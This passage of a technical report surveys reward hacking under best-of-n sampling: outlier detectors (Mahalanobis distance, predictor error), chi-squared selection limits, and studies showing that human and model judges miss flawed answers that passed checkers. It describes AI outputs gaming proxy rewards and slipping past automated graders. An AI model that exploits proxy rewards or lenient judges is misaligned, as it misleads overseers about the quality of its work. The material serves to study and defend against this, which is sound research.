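A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single score. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each one using the others. The vectors between layers are called hidden states. No one assigns meanings to their numbers, but answers that the reward model processes in similar ways tend to have similar hidden states.

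The obvious way to find outliers is to average the vectors of many ordinary answers and measure each new answer's straight-line distance from that average. This ignores the fact that some coordinates vary more than others and that many vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)},$$

where s is the answer's vector, μ is the average vector of ordinary answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

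Suppose there are only two coordinates, which track an answer's length and its number of reasoning steps. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because long answers usually contain many steps. An answer at (2, 2) is long and has many steps, while one at (2, −2) is equally long but has very few. Both are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 8.94. If the coordinates are jointly normal, 12% of ordinary answers have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first answer, and practically none have a larger one than the second.

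Another method is to train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the hidden states of ordinary answers. It should do well on new answers that resemble its training data and badly on others, so a large prediction error suggests an unusual answer. The idea comes from "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives extra reward for reaching situations that its predictor predicts poorly.

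Both methods need a reference set, and the result depends on which one is used. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) compares an answer's last-layer vector with those of the answers in the reward model's own preference data. This indicates whether the answer is unfamiliar to the reward model. An unfamiliar answer isn't necessarily anomalous under the base model, which might often write in a style that the preference data never included.

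### A best-of-n experiment

Yu, Wu and Block tested the prediction-error method on best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They call it "caution" because it penalizes the novelty that curiosity rewards. It works as follows:

1. The base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answers training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Nobody needs to check the answers.
2. A frozen reward model, OASST, reads the answers, and the researchers record its hidden states after the tenth layer.
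3. A separate predictor learns to reproduce these hidden states from the text. The training uses at most 5,000 examples.
4. For a new problem, the base model writes n candidates. Each one's adjusted score is its proxy score minus a multiple of the predictor's squared error, after both have been put on a common scale:

$$r_{\text{adj}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2.$$

Here r is the proxy score, T(y) is the true hidden state, P(y) is the predicted hidden state, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n selects the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

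The team compared this rule with plain best-of-n and with a rule that ignores the proxy and picks the candidate with the smallest prediction error, which might be called the most familiar one. They also tried the predictor, without retraining it, on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

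| Test | Proxy alone | Familiarity alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 and also raised the peak. On the other two tests, the best selection rule ignored the reward model. The extreme case was BigBench-Hard, where the candidate that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost never right.

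The choice of features made a large difference. The team repeated the GSM8K experiment with a randomly initialized network in place of the reward model's layers, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. With λ = 0.8, accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's features, compared with 71.2% for the proxy alone. This result illustrates Le Lan and Dinh's argument that outliers depend on how the data are represented, since the two detectors scored the same kind of answers differently enough to change accuracy by six points.

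Predictors with lower error were not better at detecting outliers. Those with the most elaborate architecture had about half the error of the simpler ones on the features they were trained to match, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2% with them, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, which makes those answers harder to spot. Depth seemed to help. In a small test on 100 problems, accuracy at the largest n rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten.

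### Were the exploiting outputs anomalous?

The paper presents the results as evidence that best-of-n selects unusual answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and that the penalty removes them. Its main example is a word problem about laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The reward model's highest-scoring answer among 1,000 candidates defines its variables, sets up equations and works through four numbered steps, but it halves David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrives at 50. With the penalty, this answer drops to 996th place.

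A reader could easily miss the mistake, but the answer also broke an instruction. The prompt asked for the result on a final line after four hash signs, and the answer has no such line. The paper itself says that this omission is probably why the detector rated the answer as unusual. The other two wrong answers that it prints as examples of high reward and low familiarity also lack the line, while all three of the correct, familiar answers have it. These examples don't show that the detector responds to faulty reasoning rather than to missing hash signs, which a one-line program could have found.

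Formatting may explain much of the improvement in accuracy. According to an appendix, most answers to easier problems contain the right number, but some don't follow the required format, and selecting by familiarity filters these out. The detector can then help even if the exploits are common. Suppose 80% of a model's answers have the required final line, and 90% of those are right. The other 20% leave it out and count as wrong, so a random answer is right 72% of the time. If the proxy gives higher scores to the style of the answers without the line, best-of-64 returns one of them almost every time, and accuracy falls to nearly zero. A detector that scores the usual format as more familiar brings accuracy back up to about 90%, even though the exploit isn't anomalous, since the base model writes it in one answer out of five.

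The results for selecting by familiarity alone also point to a general link between familiarity and correctness. If the detector only removed rare exploits, using it without the proxy would be like picking a random answer from the rest, and accuracy would hardly change. The paper's tests include n = 1, where every method returns a single random answer, so the accuracy of a random answer can't be higher than the lowest peak of any method, about 77% on GSM8K and 17% on BigBench-Hard, apart from sampling noise. Selecting the most familiar of 512 answers did better, with about 80% and 22%.

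Wrong answers aren't rare on the harder tests. At least four out of five ordinary answers to BigBench-Hard problems were marked wrong, so a wrong answer selected by best-of-n there need not be unusual.

The predictor in these tests was trained only on answers to grade-school mathematics problems, so on BigBench-Hard "familiar" means similar to those answers, even if the base model rarely writes such answers to BigBench-Hard questions. The most familiar of 512 candidates is also an extreme case, so selecting it differs from returning an average sample.

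The paper's theory assumes that any exploit is unfamiliar, so it doesn't settle the matter. It uses the simplified model described earlier, in which the proxy is the true reward plus an irrelevant component. The proxy is exactly right along the directions in which familiar answers vary and wrong only along the others. Training makes the predictor accurate along the familiar directions and leaves it at its random starting values along the rest, so its error measures how far an answer extends in unfamiliar directions. Under these assumptions, Yu, Wu and Block prove that selection with the penalty beats plain best-of-n and that its relative shortfall from perfect selection approaches zero as n grows.

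A more direct test would compare the prediction errors of high-scoring wrong answers with those of other wrong answers to the same problem, using only answers in the correct format. It should also report where the selected answer's error ranks among all n candidates, which accuracy alone can't show. If selected answers at n = 512 usually ranked in the top few percent, selection would be producing anomalous outputs by this measure.

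### Outliers after reinforcement learning

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked at individual exploiting outputs and found that they stood out clearly. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short code and then computes the reward from the code alone. For each pair of a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training maximizes

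$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta\,(K_w + K_l),$$

where r is the reward and σ the logistic function, which turns the difference in reward into a predicted probability that people prefer w. Each K is the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a fixed normal distribution. A code that always follows the fixed distribution contains no information about the answer, so the penalty makes information costly. Training should keep what helps to predict people's preferences and discard the rest.

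The team trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and, on 15 datasets, compared their outputs with those from before the training. GPT-4 labeled the exploiting outputs. In InfoRM's compressed space, these outputs had much larger Mahalanobis distances from the earlier models' answers than the other outputs did. The two groups' straight-line distances overlapped heavily, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, was close to zero for nearly all outputs.

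Miao and colleagues turned this into a measure of how badly a model exploits its reward. If the codes of ordinary answers are normally distributed, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution. The test flags an output if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be as far out. With two coordinates, the cut-off is a distance of 3.03, so in the earlier example it would flag the long answer with few steps but not the long answer with many steps. When a standard reward model served as the proxy, the share of flagged outputs stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Developers could use such a rise as a signal to stop training.

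These results don't apply directly to best-of-n, which can only return outputs sampled from the base model. A trained model isn't restricted to such outputs, and everything it writes could be an outlier.

The labels also restrict the finding to exploits that people already knew about, so the study can't show whether unrecognized exploits were outliers too. GPT-4 labeled responses using guidelines that listed familiar symptoms: excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. A fluent answer with a wrong assumption in the third step would probably have counted as normal.

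The 1% threshold also needs checking. Before testing, the researchers apply a mapping that makes exploiting outputs easier to distinguish. They also use Mahalanobis distance to keep only samples in a high-probability region, which makes the data look more normal. Removing extremes makes the reference set's spread look smaller, so more than 1% of unfiltered ordinary answers could exceed the threshold. Running the test on a fresh set of ordinary answers would show the actual false-alarm rate.

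Most importantly for best-of-n, the pattern disappeared in a standard reward model's representation, where answers were more scattered and outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. Miao and colleagues therefore recommend their measure only for InfoRM's compressed space. A standard reward model's features did work well in the GSM8K experiment, but Yu, Wu and Block checked whether avoiding outliers improved accuracy, while Miao and colleagues checked whether outliers were exploits. Both results can be true, because a detector that favours the required format could improve accuracy even if few of its outliers were exploits.

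Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. GPT-4 compared answers from Llama 2 7B models trained with and without this penalty. On prompts that tested helpfulness, where InfoRM alone had already stopped visible exploitation, GPT-4 preferred the penalized model 28.2% of the time and the unpenalized model 24.2%, with ties making up the rest. On prompts that tested harmlessness, where some exploitation remained, the figures were 39.2% and 16.3%. A general preference for familiar answers would not obviously explain why the penalty helped more where there were more exploits to remove. However, GPT-4 was both the labeler and the judge, so any exploits it overlooked would be missing from both results.

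### Limiting the whole distribution instead

A different approach is to limit how much selection may change the distribution of outputs, without trying to identify suspicious ones. Huang and colleagues developed a method of this kind, based on the fact that a proxy with small errors on ordinary samples can have much larger errors on selected ones. Let p be the base model's distribution, q the distribution after selection, and Δ(y) the size of the proxy's error on output y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

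$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\Delta\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta^2]}.$$

The last factor is the proxy's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. For best-of-n without ties, q/p is again nF^(n−1), so the factor before it is n/√(2n − 1). This equals 1.5 at n = 4, 5.7 at n = 64 and 16 at n = 512. The KL divergence grows slowly with n, but when n is large, doubling it raises this limit on the average error by about 41%.

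Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (q/p − 1)² over base-model samples. Maximizing the average proxy score minus β times this divergence gives

$$q(y) = p(y)\,\max\!\left(0, \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. (It is unrelated to the penalty strength λ in the GSM8K experiment.) An output's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ, and outputs below λ are never selected. To approximate this distribution, the algorithm estimates λ from n candidates, then accepts or rejects candidates at random according to their weights and returns the first one it accepts.

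In the calendar question from the start of the report, best-of-5 always returns the wrong answer that gave April 31 days, because it has the highest score, 1.7. A correct answer scores 1.4, and the other three score 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. With β = 0.5, the new rule sets λ to 0.4 and gives the top three answers probabilities of 52%, 40% and 8%. The third answer, which is just "92.", is also correct, so the chance of returning a correct answer rises from zero to 48%.

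The calculation uses only scores, so it reduces the wrong answer's chances even if the base model routinely makes that mistake. A penalty on unfamiliar hidden states would have no effect if the mistake produced familiar ones. However, the calculation would also reduce the chances of an answer that deserved its high score. If the 1.7 had belonged to an excellent answer, the rule would have discarded it 48% of the time.

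Yu, Wu and Block call the chi-squared method too conservative because it holds back unusual but good answers along with exploits. *From Curiosity to Caution* also notes that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* agrees that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. It also proves that if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than an alternative the paper proposes. Adam Block, one of the method's inventors, is an author of all three papers.

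The case for the method is that, for any fixed β, it guarantees a minimum quality however many candidates the model writes. Best-of-n has no such guarantee. A developer who uses it has to guess how many candidates will give the best quality, and that number may differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues also prove that if all one knows about the proxy is its average squared error on ordinary samples, no method can guarantee a substantially better result.

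In their experiments, the method did modestly better than best-of-n when n was large and untuned. With 8,192 candidates and Phi-3-Mini as the base model, it had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of test and reward model. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the team reported results for the best β while leaving n fixed.

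The right amount of caution may depend on the prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that best-of-n works well when proxy scores have a light upper tail, but that stronger limits work better when the tail is heavy, because extreme scores are then more likely to be errors. Their method estimates the tail from each prompt's candidates and adjusts the selection rule accordingly. They report that it outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences across a range of models.

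*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that conservative training on existing data made reasoning models exploit their rewards more when they later learned from new outputs. Best-of-n involves no further learning, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it suggests that keeping a model close to familiar data may not prevent it from exploiting its reward under later optimization.

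## Whether people and model judges notice

The detectors in the last section compare an answer's hidden states with those of many other answers. A reader usually has only the one answer, so researchers have to test with readers whether it seems odd. They can ask a judge whether an output is odd, whether it is correct or good, or which of two outputs best-of-n selected.

A judge can notice that an answer is odd, that it is wrong, or that best-of-n selected it, without noticing the other two. For example, "Ninety-two, like the atomic number of uranium" is odd but correct. The answer that gave April 31 days reads normally, so a judge might miss its mistake. If the judge saw it beside a plain "92." and knew that reward models give higher scores to answers with visible working, they might still rightly guess that best-of-n selected it.

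In nearly all studies, judges assess only correctness or quality. Their assessments are evidence of how conspicuous an error is mainly when they miss it. If a judge looks for errors and misses one, it was not conspicuous to that judge. Finding an error doesn't show that it was conspicuous, because the judge may have needed a long search or a calculation, and an ordinary reader might have noticed nothing.

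### Early ratings of best-of-n summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sampled summaries of Reddit posts from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They selected the best of up to 2,048 with either a reward model or ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and had people judge the results. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. The judges said only which summaries were better, so a low rating could mean either strange, garbled text or a fluent summary that left out the main point.

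Quality judgments also predicted probability poorly. When people compared two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, they preferred the one with the higher probability under that model 58.7% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 54.3%.

The paper prints some bizarre summaries. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and several end with "pls halp". Any reader would notice these, but they came from a model trained by reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of about 250 nats. Best-of-2048 has a divergence of at most 6.6 nats, and best-of-n would need around 10^109 candidates to reach 250.

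The team's tests of what its reward models preferred are more relevant to best-of-n. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller reward model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end 66% of the time. A reader who didn't know the forum would probably see nothing wrong. The larger reward model had a more obvious flaw, preferring a post's title written twice to the same title written once in 42% of cases. Best-of-n can exploit either preference only if the base model writes such summaries. The added question is probably more common than the repeated title, since the fine-tuned models' summaries of other posts often end that way.

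### False positives among accepted answers

*Mining or Synthesis?* reports human checks of mathematics answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers per problem, and the checker compared only the final answer with a key. The researchers sorted the problems into three groups by the number of attempts needed to get both an accepted and a rejected answer:

- In the first group, one of the first two answers passed and the other failed.
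- In the second, the first two failed and at least one of the next two passed.
- In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed.

Three people with doctorates in mathematics then checked 100 randomly chosen accepted answers from each group. Each answer had one reader, who did not know which group it came from. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted answers per group. The table gives the share that each judge considered false positives:

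| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, each human figure has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. The rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 35% could easily be. The groups also leave out problems on which both of the first two answers passed. These are likely to be the easiest, so the share of false positives among all accepted answers is probably below 28%.

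As noted earlier for pass/fail checkers, the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones for any one problem does not depend on how many answers the model writes. Drawing more samples can still raise the overall share of wrong answers, because it changes the mix of problems that have an accepted answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave this explanation in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* after they found that false positives became more common with more attempts at programming tasks.

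Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, show how strong the effect can be. They treat 58% of the tasks as easy, with the model writing a correct program 87% of the time, and the rest as hard, with a 13% success rate. The unit tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, false positives (wrong programs that pass) make up 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share rises because nearly all the tasks without an accepted program by the third attempt are hard, and false positives make up 63% of accepted programs on hard tasks but only 4% on easy ones, whatever the attempt.

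In the third group of the table in *Mining or Synthesis?*, final answers that match the key are rare. Flawed reasoning is common there, since the model's first four answers all failed. The table therefore doesn't show that larger batches produce stranger answers.

Another set of human checks found far fewer flaws. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) graded 105 solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote for GSM8K's grade-school math problems, all with final answers marked correct. More than 90% of the solutions were sound. On problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and one was flawed. The other three matched a wrong answer key, so the model could get credit only by making a mistake. A lucky guess may be less likely on these problems than on harder ones, and these graders may have been more lenient.

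How many flawed answers people find depends heavily on how strictly they read. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified 24 reasoning traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or later repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. A strict reader would count all 24 as flawed, while a lenient one would count only two. Each answer in *Mining or Synthesis?* had a single reader, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 49% depends on who read it.

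### How the flawed answers read

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked answers that a reward model had selected from as many as 256 candidates. Annotators checked the solutions step by step for flaws behind correct final answers, ignoring minor errors that did not affect the result. Accuracy generally rose with n whether or not flawed solutions counted as correct, but the gap between the two measures persisted.

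Four examples show how much the flaws differ in visibility:

- Llama-3.1-70B answered a competition problem in seven steps with headings such as "Simplify the formula". The steps announce calculations but never carry them out, and the correct answer, 245, appears from nowhere.
- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model maximized an expression by assuming three convenient values. It confirmed that they were allowed but not that they gave the maximum.
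- The same model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as 3.31758 when it is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.
- It also misread the definition of a tower of powers and computed the last digit of a much smaller number. Both numbers end in 6.

Anyone who reads the first answer closely will see that the work is missing, but someone skimming the headings might not. The third error is almost impossible to notice without a calculator. None of the four answers contains wording strange enough to make a reader stop.

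Such flaws are also not necessarily anomalous. Wang and colleagues found more false positives on harder problems, and more from general-purpose models than from models specialized in mathematics. Llama-3.1-70B had a higher false-positive rate than a mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made logical errors more often. If a model often skips steps, its selected answers will too, even if the selection doesn't take reasoning into account.

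The reward model may have removed some flawed solutions. When the team counted a problem as solved if any candidate had the right final answer, the share of false positives was substantially higher than among the selected answers. This may be because the reward model preferred sound reasoning, or because the more generous count includes additional problems, most of them hard, where a correct answer is more likely to be luck.

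### What model judges miss

If the human readers in *Mining or Synthesis?* were right and the model judges raised no false alarms, the DeepSeek judge caught about half of the false positives in the hardest group and the Qwen judge caught about a quarter. The actual shares would be lower if some of the judges' flags were mistaken, or higher if the human readers were too strict. Both judges reported about twice as many false positives in the hardest group as in the easiest, so they agreed with the human readers that false positives were more common in the hardest group but disagreed on how common they were.

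These judges were already old when the study came out, as were the ones that Wang and colleagues tested on 453 solutions, where even GPT-4o did poorly. Work from 2026 finds similar weaknesses in newer models. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into worked solutions and asked three models whether to accept them. Errors that left the final answer correct barely affected the results. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted the other versions:

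| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% |
| Only the final number is wrong | 18% | 34% |
| The wrong number runs through the whole solution | 25% | 54% |

The last version contains more errors than the second, but both judges accepted it more often. They seem to react partly to a mismatch between the steps and the final number. A model that makes a real mistake usually carries it through to the end, as in the calendar answer with 31 days in April, so its steps and final number agree. The third judge, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accepted 71% of solutions even when only the final number was wrong.

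Model judges can also miss defects that most people would see at once. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded 997 mathematics answers and disagreed with a rule-based checker on 127. The researchers reviewed a sample of these without knowing which grader had given which verdict, and could settle 34 cases. GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted the answer in ten, and eight of those answers broke off before reaching a result. In the other 24, the checker had failed to recognize a correct answer or had used a faulty key.

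Leniency also seems common among smaller judges. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors were wrong solutions accepted as correct. That share depends partly on how many of the solutions were wrong.

None of these judges had to say whether a text was odd. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It studies pairs of nearly identical sentences, one meant to sound acceptable and the other not. People and models tried to spot the pairs that don't work as intended, and the researchers compared their choices with other people's. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the faulty pairs and raises few false alarms. On one set of sentences, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for three people and 0.37 for five. On both sets tested, the best model did as well as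 one person but not as well as three. Even five people agreed only modestly with the others, so people's judgments of what is odd differ a good deal.

*SlopBench* (2026) studies repetitive AI writing, which readers also dislike. Visitors to a website see two unlabelled outputs and either pick the sloppier one or mark both. They marked both in 378 of 1,587 votes. The pairs come from different models, so the votes don't measure the effect of selection. They do suggest, though, that a stock phrase can annoy readers who know it well, even though it is not anomalous for the model.

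### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether exploiting outputs look different on the surface. They collected programs that passed the standard tests for two sets of programming tasks, then ran a much larger set of tests on them. They counted programs that failed the larger set as false positives, and found that weaker models produced more of them.

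The researchers also asked the models to follow four style rules: two naming conventions, a limit on the length of lines and functions, and a comment on every line. Across models, false positives broke each rule more often than correct programs did, so a reviewer who distrusted untidy code would do somewhat better than chance at finding faulty programs.

The difference may come from the tasks rather than the bugs. If hard tasks lead to both more bugs and messier code, false positives will look worse overall even if buggy and correct programs for the same task look alike. Comparing programs within each task, as the earlier formula for drift does, would settle this. The study also measured style automatically, so it doesn't show that any reader noticed the difference.

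The team read ten false positives by hand, and the examples it published look ordinary. One program, which should return the positive numbers in a list, also rounds them down to whole numbers. The standard tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Another sorts number words but drops repeats, turning "three one three" into "one three". A third writes out a sequence of numbers correctly but takes too long on large inputs. This is an error only if speed is part of the task, and a reviewer could reasonably approve it.

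### A blind test for selection

None of this research asks whether a judge can tell that an output was selected. A test could work as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw n + 1 answers from the base model. Run best-of-n on the first n and keep the last as the ordinary answer.
2. Show the selected answer and the ordinary one in random order, without scores or labels.
3. Explain best-of-n to the judge and ask which answer it selected. The judge has to choose one.

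The extra draw is needed because, as with drift, the losers in a batch are themselves a selected group. With the extra draw, a judge can achieve at most the earlier limit of n/(n + 1), or 98.5% at n = 64.

A judge who notices nothing will be right half the time. Suppose the real accuracy is 60%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level. As in the earlier calculation for drift, the gap has to cover 1.96 standard errors (here computed at 50%) plus another 0.84 (computed at 60%). With m pairs, therefore,

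$$0.6-0.5 = \frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{\sqrt m},$$

$$m = \left(\frac{0.980+0.412}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

The result is significant if the judges are right in at least 111 of the 194 pairs. Detecting an accuracy of 55% would take about 780 pairs.

The calculation assumes independent judgments, so each pair should have a different prompt and one judge. If five people judged each pair and their answers had a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 430 judgments instead of 194. Allowing judges to answer "can't tell" also raises the number of pairs needed. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a blind comparison of chatbot replies, GPT-6 Pro could not tell the two replies apart in 42% of 400 pairs. At that rate, the study would need about 340 pairs to get 194 choices.

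Judges could reach 60% accuracy from length alone, so that figure would not by itself show that selected outputs are conspicuous. With the drift estimated earlier for Skywork-Llama-8B on chat prompts, always choosing the longer answer would be right about 59% of the time at n = 64. Judges might also choose whichever answer seems better, which is a sensible strategy if the proxy tracks quality. The researchers should therefore report the accuracy of a length rule, and ask other judges which answer in each pair is better and which is odder. If people pick the selected answer as the better one 60% of the time but as the odder one only 50% of the time, selection has improved the answers without making them stand out. An oddness figure below 50% would mean that selected answers look more normal than random ones.

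Testing whether judges notice exploits would take a larger study. If one selected answer in ten exploits the proxy, 194 pairs contain about 19 exploits, far too few to analyse separately. Researchers would have to start with about 1,940 pairs to get 194 exploits, have experts identify the exploiting answers, and then show those pairs to judges who don't know what the experts found.

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onward found no study that asked judges to identify which of two outputs best-of-n had selected. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares the best of eight answers with a random answer from the same batch, on 1,000 prompts, but its judges are reward models that score only quality. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) had people check images that a model had picked from 16 candidates, but it compared them with the output of a separately trained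 model and asked which were correct.

Suitable pairs may already exist. The data that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward models include 1,376 human judgments of which was better, an ordinary summary or a best-of-8 summary from the same base model. Asking new readers which summary in each pair best-of-8 had selected would cost little, although at n = 8 even a judge who could see the proxy scores would be right only 89% of the time.

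## The arguments on whether exploiting outputs stand out

Without a blind test, arguments about whether exploits stand out rest largely on reasoning about how selection works. One argument is that exploits look ordinary because the base model wrote them. Another is that they look strange because proxies are inaccurate on strange text. Each relies on a premise that is often false, though a weaker version of each argument holds.

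### The argument that exploits blend in

1. Best-of-n returns an unaltered sample from the base model.
2. An exploit that wins often must have a base rate not far below 1/n.
3. Text that the model writes that often looks ordinary.
4. Exploits that win often therefore look ordinary.

Premise 1 is true whenever the program chooses among whole outputs, but not for stepwise selection, which can assemble an output that the base model would almost never write in one go.

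Premise 2 follows from the limit on how often a rare property can win. At n = 512, exploits need a base rate of at least one in 740 to win half the time, and about one in 4,900 to win a tenth of the time. But this limit applies to the combined base rate of all exploits. If there are a thousand kinds, each with a base rate of one in a million, up to 40% of winners at n = 512 can be exploits. A developer who read 10,000 samples would have only a 1% chance of seeing any particular kind.

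An exploit can also matter even if it is rarely selected. An exploit with a base rate of one in a million is selected at most 0.05% of the time at n = 512, but a service that answers ten million prompts a day could still return it about 5,000 times a day. The argument gives no reason to expect such an exploit to look ordinary.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because text that is ordinary for a model can look very odd to a reader. One in 500 samples from a raw pretrained model may be text repeating in a loop, a sudden change of language or a fragment of a broken file, and almost anyone would notice these.

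Replacing premise 3 with a measurement would repair the argument. If readers find a share c of the base model's ordinary samples odd, they will find at most 1 − (1 − c)^n of the winners odd. If c is 1 in 500, the limit is 0.8% at n = 4, 12% at n = 64 and 64% at n = 512. If c is 1 in 5,000, the limits are 0.08%, 1.3% and 9.7%. So the argument is strong for small batches and for models that rarely produce samples readers find odd, but it weakens as n grows.

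Even the repaired argument is about winners in general, not exploits specifically. If 2% of winners are exploits and all of those exploits are bizarre, the other 98% of winners can still look normal. A developer can conclude that bizarre exploits will be rare among winners, but not that most exploits will look ordinary.

### The argument that exploits stand out

1. The proxy scores typical outputs accurately, since it learned from outputs like them.
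2. Its large errors therefore lie among atypical outputs.
3. An exploiting output wins through a large error.
4. Exploiting outputs are therefore atypical.

Plausible wrong answers are the main problem for premise 1. The calendar answer that gave April 31 days was a common mistake, and it scored well because it showed its working. Human readers also found wrong reasoning in many mathematics answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Such errors occur in the kind of text the model often writes.

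Reward models are also less accurate on familiar text than the premise suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. The models agreed with people's choices on 71.4% of the pairs of summaries and 69.2% of the pairs of chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between people rather than errors in the reward models, but the models could still make many mistakes on typical outputs.

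Some reward model errors even favour common text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They found that the models overvalued frequent tokens. A proxy with this bias would tend to select text that is less anomalous than average.

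Premise 3 also requires more than an exploit needs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 512 candidates scores only about 0.3 standard deviations above the second best on average, so a modest scoring error on an ordinary answer can determine which candidate is selected.

Khalaf and colleagues built a case in which errors were confined to high scores. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the proxy. They then set the true score equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring summaries, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. Even with only the top 5% affected, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true score from roughly 50 candidates onwards. A summary in the top 5% is not very rare, and nothing in this design requires the affected summaries to read differently from the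 rest.

The argument can also use "typical" in two senses. Premise 1 is most plausible for outputs that resemble the proxy's training data, but the conclusion is about outputs typical of the base model, and these may not be the same outputs.

A narrower argument does work. Suppose the proxy's error on a typical output is never more than δ in either direction. If a typical output wins, its true quality is at least its proxy score minus δ. Its proxy score is at least that of any other typical candidate, which in turn is at least that candidate's quality minus δ. Therefore

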